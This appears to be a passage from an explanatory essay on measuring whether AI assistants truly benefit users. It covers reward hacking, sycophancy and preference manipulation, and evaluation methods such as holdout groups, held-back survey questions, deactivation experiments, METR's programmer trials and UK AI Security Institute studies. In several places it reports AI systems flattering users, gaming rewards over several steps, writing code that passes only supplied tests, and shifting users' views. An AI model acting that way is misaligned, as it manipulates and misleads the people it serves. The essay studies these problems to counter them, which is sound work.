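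*MONA* presents this method as a way to reduce multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score over several steps without doing what the designer intended. It describes single-step reward hacking as easier to address, but the method doesn't prevent that kind, which includes a compliment that earns a thumbs-up on the same reply. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated one of the original experiments and confirmed that the method avoided the reward hacking that ordinary reinforcement learning produced. But when a learned model supplied the overseer's approval, the system was less capable than one with ideal approval. A developer would face the same problem because it has no ideal overseer for advice about people's lives.

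Ignoring later rewards can also make a system overlook harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that considers only the next click, and so shows clickbait even though this makes users distrust its recommendations and click less in future. Looking further ahead would lead the system to avoid clickbait, but would also make it worthwhile to turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. They conclude that no choice of time horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

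### Which of a person's views should count

A developer also has to decide which of a user's successive views the assistant should serve. Each of the eight standards that Carroll and colleagues compare meets a difficulty:

| View that counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The final view | Ignores every earlier objection, so persuasion pays even more |
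| The initial view | Gives no weight to later changes of mind |
| The views the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on those views, and can still reward influence |
| The view at each moment, provided the system does not alter how views develop | May permit little besides doing nothing |
| The view at each moment, with no regard for the future | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
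| One view chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
| Every view the person could come to hold, each of which must rate the system at least as good as its absence | Often permits only inaction |

They compare the usual way of training assistants on human feedback to the final-view standard, because people rate replies after reading them, when flattery or an authoritative tone may already have swayed their judgment.

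Relying on the user's initial view can go wrong, though it seems safer because the assistant can't change what somebody wanted before they met. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry. If he then hates being a poet, the assistant will keep pushing, because only his original view counts.

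Under Armstrong and colleagues' definition, learning Derek's original ambition could be uninfluenceable, like reading the envelope from an hour ago. The assistant can't change that standard, but it still has a reason to change Derek. Protecting the ratings from influence therefore doesn't guarantee that the assistant will leave users' views alone.

The envelope that people would have written without the system corresponds to the fourth standard in the table. Using this standard would protect the man who quarrelled with his brother, but it would judge a chemistry tutor by the tastes a student would have had if she had never discovered that she liked chemistry.

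Reflective endorsement belongs under the seventh standard, since it treats one view as authoritative. The developer has to decide how much information, time and distance from the assistant a user needs before his opinion counts. Different choices could give different answers, and no training algorithm can determine which is right.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on Carroll and colleagues' work and argues that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable, so developers should judge kinds of influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. The eighth standard could still serve as a warning sign. If users' views of an assistant before they started, during use and after a break are all favourable, the choice between them matters little.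 If the earlier view is strongly negative, as Derek's later one is, somebody should look at why.

### Recent experiments on language models

Some recent work on language models tries to reduce flattery without settling whose view should count. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) replaced a single training score with five, which reward a model for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the material it is given, keeping its position consistent, avoiding mere agreement and being factually correct. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained. It also fell by up to 17 points on a separate test that hints at the answer the user wants, although the training had not included that kind of pressure.

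Scoring a reply's facts and its agreement with the user separately has an advantage over a thumbs-up, which doesn't show which of the two the user liked. Separate scores are most useful when the developer has evidence to check the reply against. The developer has less evidence about, for example, a quarrel between brothers, and a model that learned only to resist pressure could defend a bad first opinion as firmly as a good one.

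In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) try to limit what a model learns from a flawed training signal without changing the signal. They add an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. For example, if the sample answers contain code that passes only the supplied tests, the prompt asks for such code. When the request is removed at test time, the model shows less of the behaviour.

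This worked in four settings without much loss of the abilities the researchers wanted to teach. A developer with flattering sample answers could try the same by adding a request for flattery to each prompt. But the developer has to know which behaviour to name, and OpenAI's testers had not recognised the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. The published example also used training on sample answers, not reinforcement learning on live ratings.

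### Keeping ratings out of the reward, or limiting them

The simplest measure is to leave users' ratings out of the reward. Training then doesn't reward a compliment that gets a thumbs-up, unless another part of the reward also favours it. Developers can still read low-rated conversations to find faults, which is how Meta found that its chatbots were replying to Hindi speakers in English. But if developers also use ratings to choose which version to launch, they will still select for flattery.

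A developer that wants to keep ratings in the reward can limit their weight. In Meta's experiment with Love reactions, Han and colleagues judged that the lower of their two weights, 0.1, gave a healthy balance between Love reactions and helpfulness. They recommend testing several weights and comparing the results. The comparison needs a measure of quality that does not depend on the ratings, because the highest weight would look best if judged by Love reactions alone.

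They also suggest counting the predicted hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is high. In the earlier business plan example, a minimum score of 0.85 would exclude the agreeable answer, which scored 0.7, however popular it was. A weight alone can't guarantee this, because enough extra approval can make up for any loss of helpfulness.

Even with a minimum quality score, training will still give up a little quality for approval if approval decides among all the answers that pass. An answer with a quality score of 0.86 and approval of 0.8 will beat the blunt answer, which has 0.9 and 0.6. The minimum also depends on accurate grading, because the agreeable answer will pass if a careless grader scores it at 0.85, as in the earlier example.

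### Judges who took no part in the conversation

The grader can be a person who did not take part in the conversation, or a model trained on such people's judgements. An outside person has not had weeks of sympathy from the assistant and has no stake in being right in the user's quarrel. In the example of the two versions, compliments raise users' approval by 20 points. If they raised an outside grader's approval by only 5 points, because they praise somebody else, three-quarters of the incentive would disappear.

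The remaining 5 points matter because training can exploit even a small preference. Outside judges read the same confident prose as the user and may not notice what it leaves out. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) also found in *Alignment Tampering* that selecting replies with independent reward models could amplify a bias those models had no preference for, if the biased replies were better in other ways. If a model's warmest and most flattering replies are also its clearest, a fair judge will choose them for their clarity, and training will increase both the clarity and the flattery.

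The judge's independence depends on what she sees. If she reads the whole conversation, she reads the man's latest account of his brother, which the assistant has already influenced. She could instead judge possible replies to his first message, which he wrote before the assistant had said anything. She should not see his reaction either, because it may reveal that he wants agreement, as probably happened with Zhang and colleagues' rating model.

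Removing this context also removes information. An outsider may not know that a user has already tried the obvious solution, or that he wants comfort now and advice later. If he describes a quarrel, the outsider hears only his side, as the assistant does. The user can say whether a recipe worked or a reply missed the point, which an outsider may be unable to judge. Human judges cost money, and the developer needs users' permission to show them private conversations.

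A developer can ask each group to judge what it is likely to know about. Users can report whether the code ran, while outsiders compare replies about who was to blame for a quarrel. Neither group sees much of an assistant's long-term effects. Sharma and colleagues warn that ordinary preference models may not reduce the risk of an assistant taking over users' judgement if the training data mainly capture immediate satisfaction. They propose training these models to account for users' empowerment directly. In the man's case, that could mean scoring a reply that asks what his brother would say higher than one that tells him what to think.

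## Comparison groups and questions kept out of optimisation

A developer that changes its training in one of these ways can't use the ratings it trains on to tell whether the change worked, because training raises those ratings whatever else it does. Holdout groups and held-back questions provide better evidence. A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of people who don't get the product, or don't get a change to it. Their answers show what everyone else would have reported without it. A held-back question is one whose answers the developer never uses to train the assistant or decide what to launch. Those answers show whether a gain on the optimised measure extends to one that nobody optimised.

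Suppose a developer spends a year training its assistant to earn more thumbs-up, but keeps a random 1 per cent of users on the January version. In December it asks all users whether the assistant has had a good effect on their lives, a question it kept out of training.

| | January version (holdout group) | December version |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that are thumbs-up (optimised) | 80% | 87% |
| Users who report a good effect on their lives (held back) | 62% | 61% |

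If 66 per cent had reported a good effect in January, the figure would have fallen by 5 points. It also fell among the holdout group, whose assistant had not changed, perhaps because of bad news about AI. Without that group, a developer might blame its training for the fall. Without the held-back question, it would see only the 7-point gain in thumbs-up.

### Running a holdout

The developer has to assign people to the holdout group at random, because people who choose to stop using a product differ from those who continue. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, for about a year. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Keeping them in the analysis reduces survivorship bias, but they may have stopped because their lives were already going differently, so they can't replace a holdout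 group.

Both groups then get the same questions on the same days, through a single channel that doesn't require the app, such as email.

The questions must also make sense to people without the product, who can report how lonely they are or how many hours they worked, but not whether the assistant has been good for them. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), some people discussed emotional topics with a chatbot while others wrote about the same topics in a journal, and both groups rated their happiness. The chatbot group reported being happier, though the ratings covered only the moments after a brief conversation. The result also depends on what the comparison group did, since talking to a friend might have made people happier than either activity.

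A holdout from the whole product measures the assistant's effects but not whether users endorse them. A user might, for example, accept being slightly lonelier in exchange for finishing work earlier. Users need to know about these effects to make an informed judgement, so the developer could show them the results and ask whether they still approve. When the holdout withholds only a change to the product, both groups are users and can answer the endorsement question directly.

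The developer compares the groups as assigned, including people who never used the assistant or stopped using it. For example, it might offer the assistant to 1,000 randomly chosen people, withhold it from 1,000 others, and ask everyone three months later whether the past week went well.

| | Week went well |
|---|---|
| Offered the assistant and still using it (600 people) | 70% |
| Offered the assistant but not using it (400) | 35% |
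| Everyone offered the assistant (1,000) | 56% |
| Holdout group (1,000) | 50% |

Users are doing 35 points better than non-users, but mostly because people whose lives were going well were more likely to take up the assistant and keep it. Offering the assistant raised scores by 6 points on average. If the offer had no effect on the 400, the whole gain came from the 600 users, and the assistant helped them by 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 points on average. This estimate is unreliable if some of the 400 tried the assistant and quit because it had harmed them.

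A holdout can fail if its members use another assistant instead. If half of them sign up with a rival, the comparison no longer shows what life is like without an assistant. Holdouts are also expensive, because the developer has to survey many people and, when holding back a change, keep an old version running. A margin of error of 1 percentage point on the difference requires answers from about 20,000 people in each group. Some changes shouldn't be held back at all, since it would be wrong to withhold a safety fix for the sake of a survey.

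A long-running holdout can expose an error that builds up over many A/B tests. Suppose a team tests 40 changes in a year, none of which affects endorsement, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the team launches every change with a positive result, it will launch about 20, with an average apparent gain of 0.8 points. These gains add up to 16 points, but the holdout group, still using the January version, will endorse the assistant just as much as everyone else.

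### When one group answers more often

Random assignment makes the groups alike on the first day, but having the assistant can affect who answers, so the groups may differ by the last survey. Worst-case bounds still apply, but they are often too wide to be useful. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2009) develops a method that gives narrower ones.

Suppose a developer assigns 100 people to use an assistant and 100 to a holdout group without it, then asks them all to rate their lives from 0 to 10. In the assistant group 80 people answer, 20 with each of the ratings 4, 6, 7 and 9, for an average of 6.5. In the holdout group 60 people answer, with an average of 6. The assistant group's average is half a point higher, but this may not be the assistant's effect, because 20 more people answered in that group.

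Lee's method assumes that the assistant made some people more likely to answer and nobody less likely. Then 60 of the 80 would have answered anyway, and they are comparable with the 60 in the holdout group. The other 20 are a quarter of those who answered:

share to remove = (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ 0.80 = 25%.

Nobody knows which 20 they are, so the developer calculates the effect at both extremes. If they gave the lowest ratings, removing them leaves an average of 7.33 and an effect of +1.33. If they gave the highest, the average is 5.67 and the effect is −0.33. The true effect lies between those figures, apart from sampling error. Worst-case bounds would run from −2.4 to +3.6, because they allow any rating for everyone who did not answer.

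The narrower range covers fewer people, since it describes only those who would answer with or without the assistant. It also depends on the assumption that the assistant shifts everyone's willingness to answer in the same direction. That could easily be wrong here, because an assistant may make contented users more willing to answer its maker's survey while driving away people it has harmed. If it gains 10 respondents of the first kind and loses 10 of the second, the response rates will be equal, the method will remove nobody, and the result will still be biased. As a partial check when the rates match, Lee suggests comparing the respondents in the two groups on characteristics recorded at the start. A clear difference suggests that the assumption has failed.

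Lee used the method to study Job Corps, an American residential training programme for disadvantaged young people. Researchers had randomly barred 5,977 eligible applicants from the programme for three years. Wages were missing for everyone without a job, and the programme affected who had one. Four years after assignment, the worst-case bounds on its wage effect were −75 and +80 per cent. With trimming, and allowing for sampling error, Lee could rule out effects below −3.7 or above 11.2 per cent.

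### Effects that take months to appear

Most A/B tests end before users have had time to change. Suppose a more flattering assistant raises approval by 4 points at once, but people gradually tire of it, which eventually lowers approval by 10 points. If the loss after *t* days is 10 × (1 − e^(−*t*/60)), the new version leads by 2.9 points after a week, so a one-week test would favour it, but it falls behind after about a month and trails by 3.8 points after 90 days.

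Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google measured a slow effect of this kind. People who see many poor ads learn to ignore them, so showing more ads can raise income today but reduce clicks later. Running an ordinary A/B test for longer did not reliably reveal the slow effect, because the immediate difference between the versions shifted with the seasons and other changes to the system, and even small shifts could hide it.

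They solved this by following the test with a period in which both groups saw the same thing, so any remaining difference in behaviour must come from what people had seen before. To avoid waiting until the end, the team also gave the new version to a fresh random group each day, drawn from people who normally saw the old one. The fresh group and the long-term group saw identical pages that day, but only the long-term group had spent months adapting. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along curves like the one in the example.

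These studies contributed to Google's decision to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the change was good for both users and the business. Short tests might have supported the opposite decision. But each study usually took about three months of treatment, so even Google had few results to learn from.

A developer could give one group a flattering assistant and another a plain one for three months, then give both the plain one. If the first group then rates it 6 points lower than the second, the earlier version has changed them, but the ratings alone don't show how. People in that group may have come to need compliments, or they may miss a version that was also more useful. Google measured clicks, so it didn't face this difficulty in the same form. To interpret the 6 points, the developer would have to ask about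 something other than the assistant, such as whether people had made up with someone after a quarrel.

### Paying people to stop

Researchers can't randomly assign existing users to never having had a product, but they can pay them to give it up for a while. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this with Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being.

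The American Economic Association's *The trade-offs of logging off* (2020) reports that the 2,743 users recruited wanted an average of $180 to give up Facebook for a month. After a month away, they valued Facebook $14 to $18 less, a fall of 8 to 10 per cent, and they used it less after the experiment. Participants said they had missed Facebook, but eight in ten said the break had been good for them.

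Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual ways of valuing a product, from what people would pay for it or accept to give it up, may overstate its benefit. A developer that treats users' reluctance to leave as endorsement could make the same mistake. But most of the $180 remained after the break, so the participants had not decided they were better off without Facebook. The effect on mood may also be small. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports two later experiments, in which six weeks away improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, compared with one week away.

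Researchers have begun to run such experiments with chatbots. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier 28-day trial with close to 1,000 people, but it compared different ways of using ChatGPT rather than comparing use with abstention. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Because both groups had to abstain, the researchers hoped participants would be less likely to drop out or to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

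Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, enough to move a person from the median to about the 46th percentile. That group also saw more people in person. Some asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or time spent working. Since 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, few would have thought to mention loneliness if a survey had asked how the assistant affected them.

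The sample included only people willing to stop using an assistant for $40 a week. This excluded the people who value an assistant most, who may be those it helps most or those most attached to it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has also had trouble recruiting people to work without AI.

Response rates also differed. The last survey of the main experiment reached 85.9 per cent of the 14-day group but only 74.3 per cent of the one-day group, possibly because the 14-day group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group $5.71. Lee's method would remove 13.6 per cent of the 14-day group's answers, or about 36 of 263. If loneliness scores follow a normal distribution, this shifts the average by about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction, so the range around an effect of 0.10 would include zero. This is a severe test, and using each person's pre-experiment score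 would narrow the range. Zhao and colleagues instead assumed that dropouts resembled participants with similar recorded answers who stayed, and a second adjustment for dropouts gave similar results. The finding is plausible, but it needs repeating with more even response rates.

### Asking people during time away

A break also lets a developer ask users for their opinions when the assistant has not spoken to them for a while. The users can see what it had been doing for them, and it can't soothe or flatter them between questions. In Oh, Lee and colleagues' *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), ten frequent users in South Korea kept diaries during four working days without language models. Slow searches frustrated them, and one compared the experience to living without a dishwasher. They also felt that the work they finished was more their own, and some found colleagues' help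 better than the model's.

People can miss an assistant without endorsing it, just as smokers who quit miss cigarettes in the first week whatever they think of smoking. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reports that some young adults feel distress when chatbots are unavailable. A developer that surveyed users on their second day without access might record this distress as proof of the assistant's value. Habit isn't always strong, though. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to a daily chatbot conversation or daily word games for three weeks. Afterwards, 14 of the 65 people in the chatbot group carried on, compared with 40 of the 65 in the word game group.

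A short break can also make an assistant look less valuable than it is. One of the ten diarists put tasks off until the study was over, and another said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due. Others thought that anyone who gave up language models while others kept using them would fall behind. Like the students in the TikTok and Instagram experiments, they might answer differently if everyone stopped at once.

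The assistant may have caused part of the loss that people report after years of use. Suppose a programmer would finish 100 tasks a month if she had never had an assistant, and finishes 110 with one. Her own skills have faded, so when researchers take it away she finishes 90. The withdrawal experiment shows a benefit of 20 tasks, while a holdout that began before she adopted the assistant would show 10. One of the diarists, a junior developer, said he could not catch a bug without help. The error can run the other way with relationships, because two weeks is long enough to call a friend but may be too short to repair a lapsed friendship.

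Time away from the assistant doesn't undo beliefs either. The man who quarrelled with his brother may spend a month without it and still see the quarrel the way the assistant described it. He would need to hear his brother's account as well as take the break.

A developer can learn more by asking several times, during the break and after people return. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the 14-day group did not feel significantly more competent or autonomous than the one-day group when the break ended, but did two weeks later. The effect may have taken time to appear, or the groups may have differed by chance among the smaller number of people who answered the follow-up. Logs are a useful check on these answers. People in the 14-day group reported using AI less than the others after the experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant in the ChatGPT records that 326 participants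 shared.

### Questions held back from training and launches

A held-back question is much easier to run than a holdout. The developer asks it of a random sample of users and keeps the answers out of the training data and away from the people who choose which version to launch. The main difficulty is keeping to this rule, since a team with two close candidates will want to look at every number it has.

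The held-back question should cover something the optimised measure could miss. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People search more often at first because they haven't found what they wanted, but more of them eventually leave. A team that optimised the number of searches would think it was succeeding, but a held-back measure of departures would show that it wasn't. If a developer trains on "Was this reply helpful?" and holds back "Was this reply useful?", a reply that compliments the user will raise the scores on both questions.

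Even a well-chosen question goes to people the assistant has influenced. Alice, whose assistant soothed her into eating badly, would say she was satisfied even if nobody had trained the assistant on that question. A gap between the two measures is therefore better evidence of a problem than agreement is of its absence. But a gap can also have an innocent cause. For example, faster code may earn more thumbs-up without improving users' lives enough to change how they answer a question about their lives.

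A held-back question loses its value once launches depend on it. Suppose many candidate versions benefit users equally, but small differences in tone shift the answers to that question by anything from −3 to +3 points, spread evenly. If the team ignores the question when choosing a version, the launched version's shift will average zero. If it launches the top scorer, the shift will be close to +3. If it uses the question only to reject versions that score more than 2 points below the average, the shift among the remaining versions will average +0.5. Rejecting the worst scorers therefore introduces less bias than picking the best, but the bias accumulates if the team does it repeatedly.

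Developers can also optimise for a survey question without using its answers directly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), which concerns recommendation systems, notes that platforms may rely on survey answers or on predictions of them. If a developer trains a model to predict how users would answer a question and then rewards the assistant for high predictions, that question is no longer kept out of optimisation.

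Hohnhold and colleagues did something similar at Google because three-month studies were too slow for everyday decisions. They built a model that predicted long-term effects from short-term measures, and used it to set goals for the ads system. Such a model can be accurate for past changes but wrong for changes that a team selects because the model predicts good results, as happened with Meta's prediction of hearts. The remedy is to keep running long studies on some of the selected changes.

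A question kept out of optimisation must still be able to affect decisions, or it would protect nobody. A developer can meet both needs by writing several questions in advance and using each for one review. If thumbs-up have risen over the year while answers to this year's question have become less favourable, the developer stops trusting thumbs-up and investigates. After the review, the developer allows optimisation on that question and uses a new one for the next review.

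## Independent randomised studies compared with developers' own figures

Even if a developer doesn't optimise its assistant for the answers to a question, it still chose the question and can decide not to publish the answers. In an independent randomised study, people who neither make nor sell the product choose the questions and randomly assign what each participant uses. Such studies usually differ from a developer's own figures in several ways at once.

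| | Developer's own figures | Independent randomised study |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Current users who choose to respond, sometimes millions | Paid volunteers, from a dozen or so to a few thousand |
| Outcome | Ratings, return visits, benefits that users report | Outcomes fixed in advance, such as time taken or loneliness |
| Duration | One reply, or years of logs | Usually one session to a few weeks |
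| Comparison group | Often none | Chosen at random, though its members may also use AI |
| Who decides to publish | The developer | The researchers |

When the two kinds of evidence disagree, any row of the table could be the reason. For example, the people who answer a developer's survey may really have gained more than the volunteers in a trial. A disagreement is easier to interpret when the same people supply both figures.

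### Programmers who believed they were faster

METR collected both figures in an experiment with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

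Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent.

If an AI company had surveyed these 16 programmers, it could have reported a 20 per cent time saving in good faith. Better sampling or a longer delay would not have helped, because the programmers had already finished the work when they gave their estimate. They had done each task either with AI or without it, so they had to guess how long it would have taken the other way.

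A programmer who learned the true figure might still approve of the assistant, since 119 minutes of easy work can be better than 100 minutes of hard work. But reflective endorsement requires an informed user, and these users were wrong about whether the tool saved them time.

The margin of error for the increase in time runs from 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers reported their own times, although they also recorded their screens. Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI slows down programmers in general. These programmers knew their projects very well, and the projects had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code, which left an assistant less room to help.

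Earlier studies had found large benefits from AI. Becker and colleagues cite two in which people finished set coding tasks 56 and 21 per cent faster with AI, and a third in which people with AI met a task's requirements at a 65 per cent higher rate. Studies of ordinary work found that output rose by 14 to 51 per cent, measured by lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague reviews).

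Becker and colleagues object that the set tasks were artificial. One was to write a very basic web server, which resembles much of AI models' training data. They add that output can rise without more work getting done if an assistant writes longer code or a programmer splits one change into several. METR avoided this by having programmers define each task before the coin flip. These objections are good reasons not to expect a 56 per cent gain from experts working on their own projects, but they don't rule out a gain for newcomers. Other research generally finds that AI helps less experienced workers more.

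Companies' figures have the same weakness. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that an internal Anthropic study reported a large self-assessed gain and more accepted pull requests per engineer per day. It classes the second figure as volume rather than productivity. It also describes data from Faros AI on 22,000 programmers up to May 2026. Their individual gains had lasted, but code review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster. A programmer can truthfully tell a survey that AI has sped up his own work, but his answer leaves out the extra time a colleague now spends checking it.

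### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first experiment, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning programmers (margin of error from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more) and by 4 per cent for the new ones (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both ranges include no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most were missing.

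More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for 30 of them and makes no difference to the other 70. Across all 100 tasks, AI saves 15 per cent of her time. If she withholds 20 of the 30 from the experiment, only 10 of the remaining 80 tasks benefit, and the measured saving is about 6 per cent. Randomisation can't correct this, because she chooses which tasks to submit before the coin flip.

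METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more reluctant to give up AI. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest of these tasks, working without AI will look quicker than it is. Other programmers found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they did something else while an AI agent worked on it.

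Surveys of retained users often make a product look better than it is, but METR's experiment was missing the keenest users, which biased the results against the product. An AI company could fairly raise the same objection to any trial that asks people to give up its assistant.

But a programmer's refusal to work without AI shows only that he values it. The 16 programmers in the first experiment also thought AI was saving them time. METR believes AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026, partly because participants said so, but acknowledges that such reports can be quite unreliable.

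The two experiments also can't show how much the tools improved. The 19 per cent slowdown in the first covers all 16 programmers, but the 18 per cent saving in the second covers only the 10 who returned, for a third of the pay.

METR is considering several changes, each with a drawback. Assigning each person to do all their tasks either with or without AI would give them less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent withholding but make the work less realistic. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules.

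### Four weeks with ChatGPT

To study an assistant's effect on people's social lives, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI compared a randomised trial with data from ChatGPT. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, and Phang and colleagues report the platform analysis. The same eleven people wrote both papers, seven from MIT and four from OpenAI, so the trial was not independent of ChatGPT's maker.

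In a trial by Fang and colleagues, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and spent less time with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the time of year as the cause of these changes.

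They also found that the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than the text group, after adjusting for how long people talked each day. This adjustment weakens the comparison. People talked for 4.35 minutes a day by text and 6.16 with the expressive voice, so someone who talked for six minutes was unusually keen in the text group but typical in the expressive-voice group. Random assignment doesn't make these two sets of users comparable.

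Heavier users ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than lighter users, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness during the month may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

OpenAI ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed two groups of Advanced Voice Mode users. One was a random sample, and the other was people who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The survey received 4,076 responses in November 2024. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, and only a minority in each considered ChatGPT a friend. But the classifiers detected emotional content more often in the heaviest users' conversations.

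Phang and colleagues warn that people chose whether to answer, so the responses may not represent either group. The survey also appeared only on ChatGPT's website, but the voice feature was at first available only on phones. People who talked to ChatGPT only on their phones would never have seen the survey, and they may well include many of the heaviest voice users.

The platform data cover people who chose to use ChatGPT, including some who used it far more than anyone in the trial. The trial measured loneliness before and after use, which isn't possible with conversation logs. Heavy use was associated with signs of dependence in both, which makes the link more believable but doesn't settle its cause. OpenAI staff co-authored this unfavourable finding, so a developer's involvement doesn't always prevent such results from being published.

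### The first conversation and the weeks after it

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has helped run two larger trials that measured people both immediately and later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports one of them, run by researchers based mainly at the institute and the University of Oxford. They altered the open model Llama-3.1-70B to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

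After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings fell by about 0.17 points a session for the warm versions and rose by about 0.19 for the cold ones. The two were about equally helpful throughout. A short A/B test would therefore have exaggerated the warm versions' lead, though it would have picked the same winner as a four-week test. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions.

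People with a warm version reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and this difference grew over the month. They also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A developer that judged its product by whether people wanted to come back would have considered the warm versions a success, even though people's pleasure in them was fading. Over the month, warmth made no detectable difference to people's emotional health or to their loneliness and social contact.

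Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment behaviourally by letting people spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI. Overall, 44 per cent did so, but the warm versions as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. The evidence that warmth increases attachment therefore comes mostly from self-reports.

The other trial tested advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 people in Britain to talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Most of the researchers worked at the institute. Two had ties to Limbic AI, a London company that makes mental-health software. Limbic had no product in the trial, but it might benefit from a poor result for a general assistant.

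Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, they gave ratings about 1 point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not followed it. A developer could conclude from these figures alone that people use its assistant's advice and benefit from it.

That conclusion would be premature. The control group, who talked about hobbies, also got suggestions from GPT-4o. Of these people, 59.5 per cent followed some, and following them was associated with the same 1-point difference. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who say they followed advice may also tend to say they feel better, perhaps because they think the researchers expect it.

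On a combined measure of well-being, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower straight after the conversation than the control group, who had chatted about a hobby. At the follow-up, the two groups scored about the same. The immediate result alone would have made advice look harmful, but the difference arose mainly because the hobby chat had briefly cheered people up. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so it can't show how either conversation compares with talking to a friend or having no conversation.

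Luettgau and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had information about the person, such as age and answers to questions about the problem, people followed its advice slightly more often (77.7 against 73.6 per cent) and reported slightly better well-being weeks later. Even so, they did no better than the people who had talked about hobbies.

### A developer's own randomised trial

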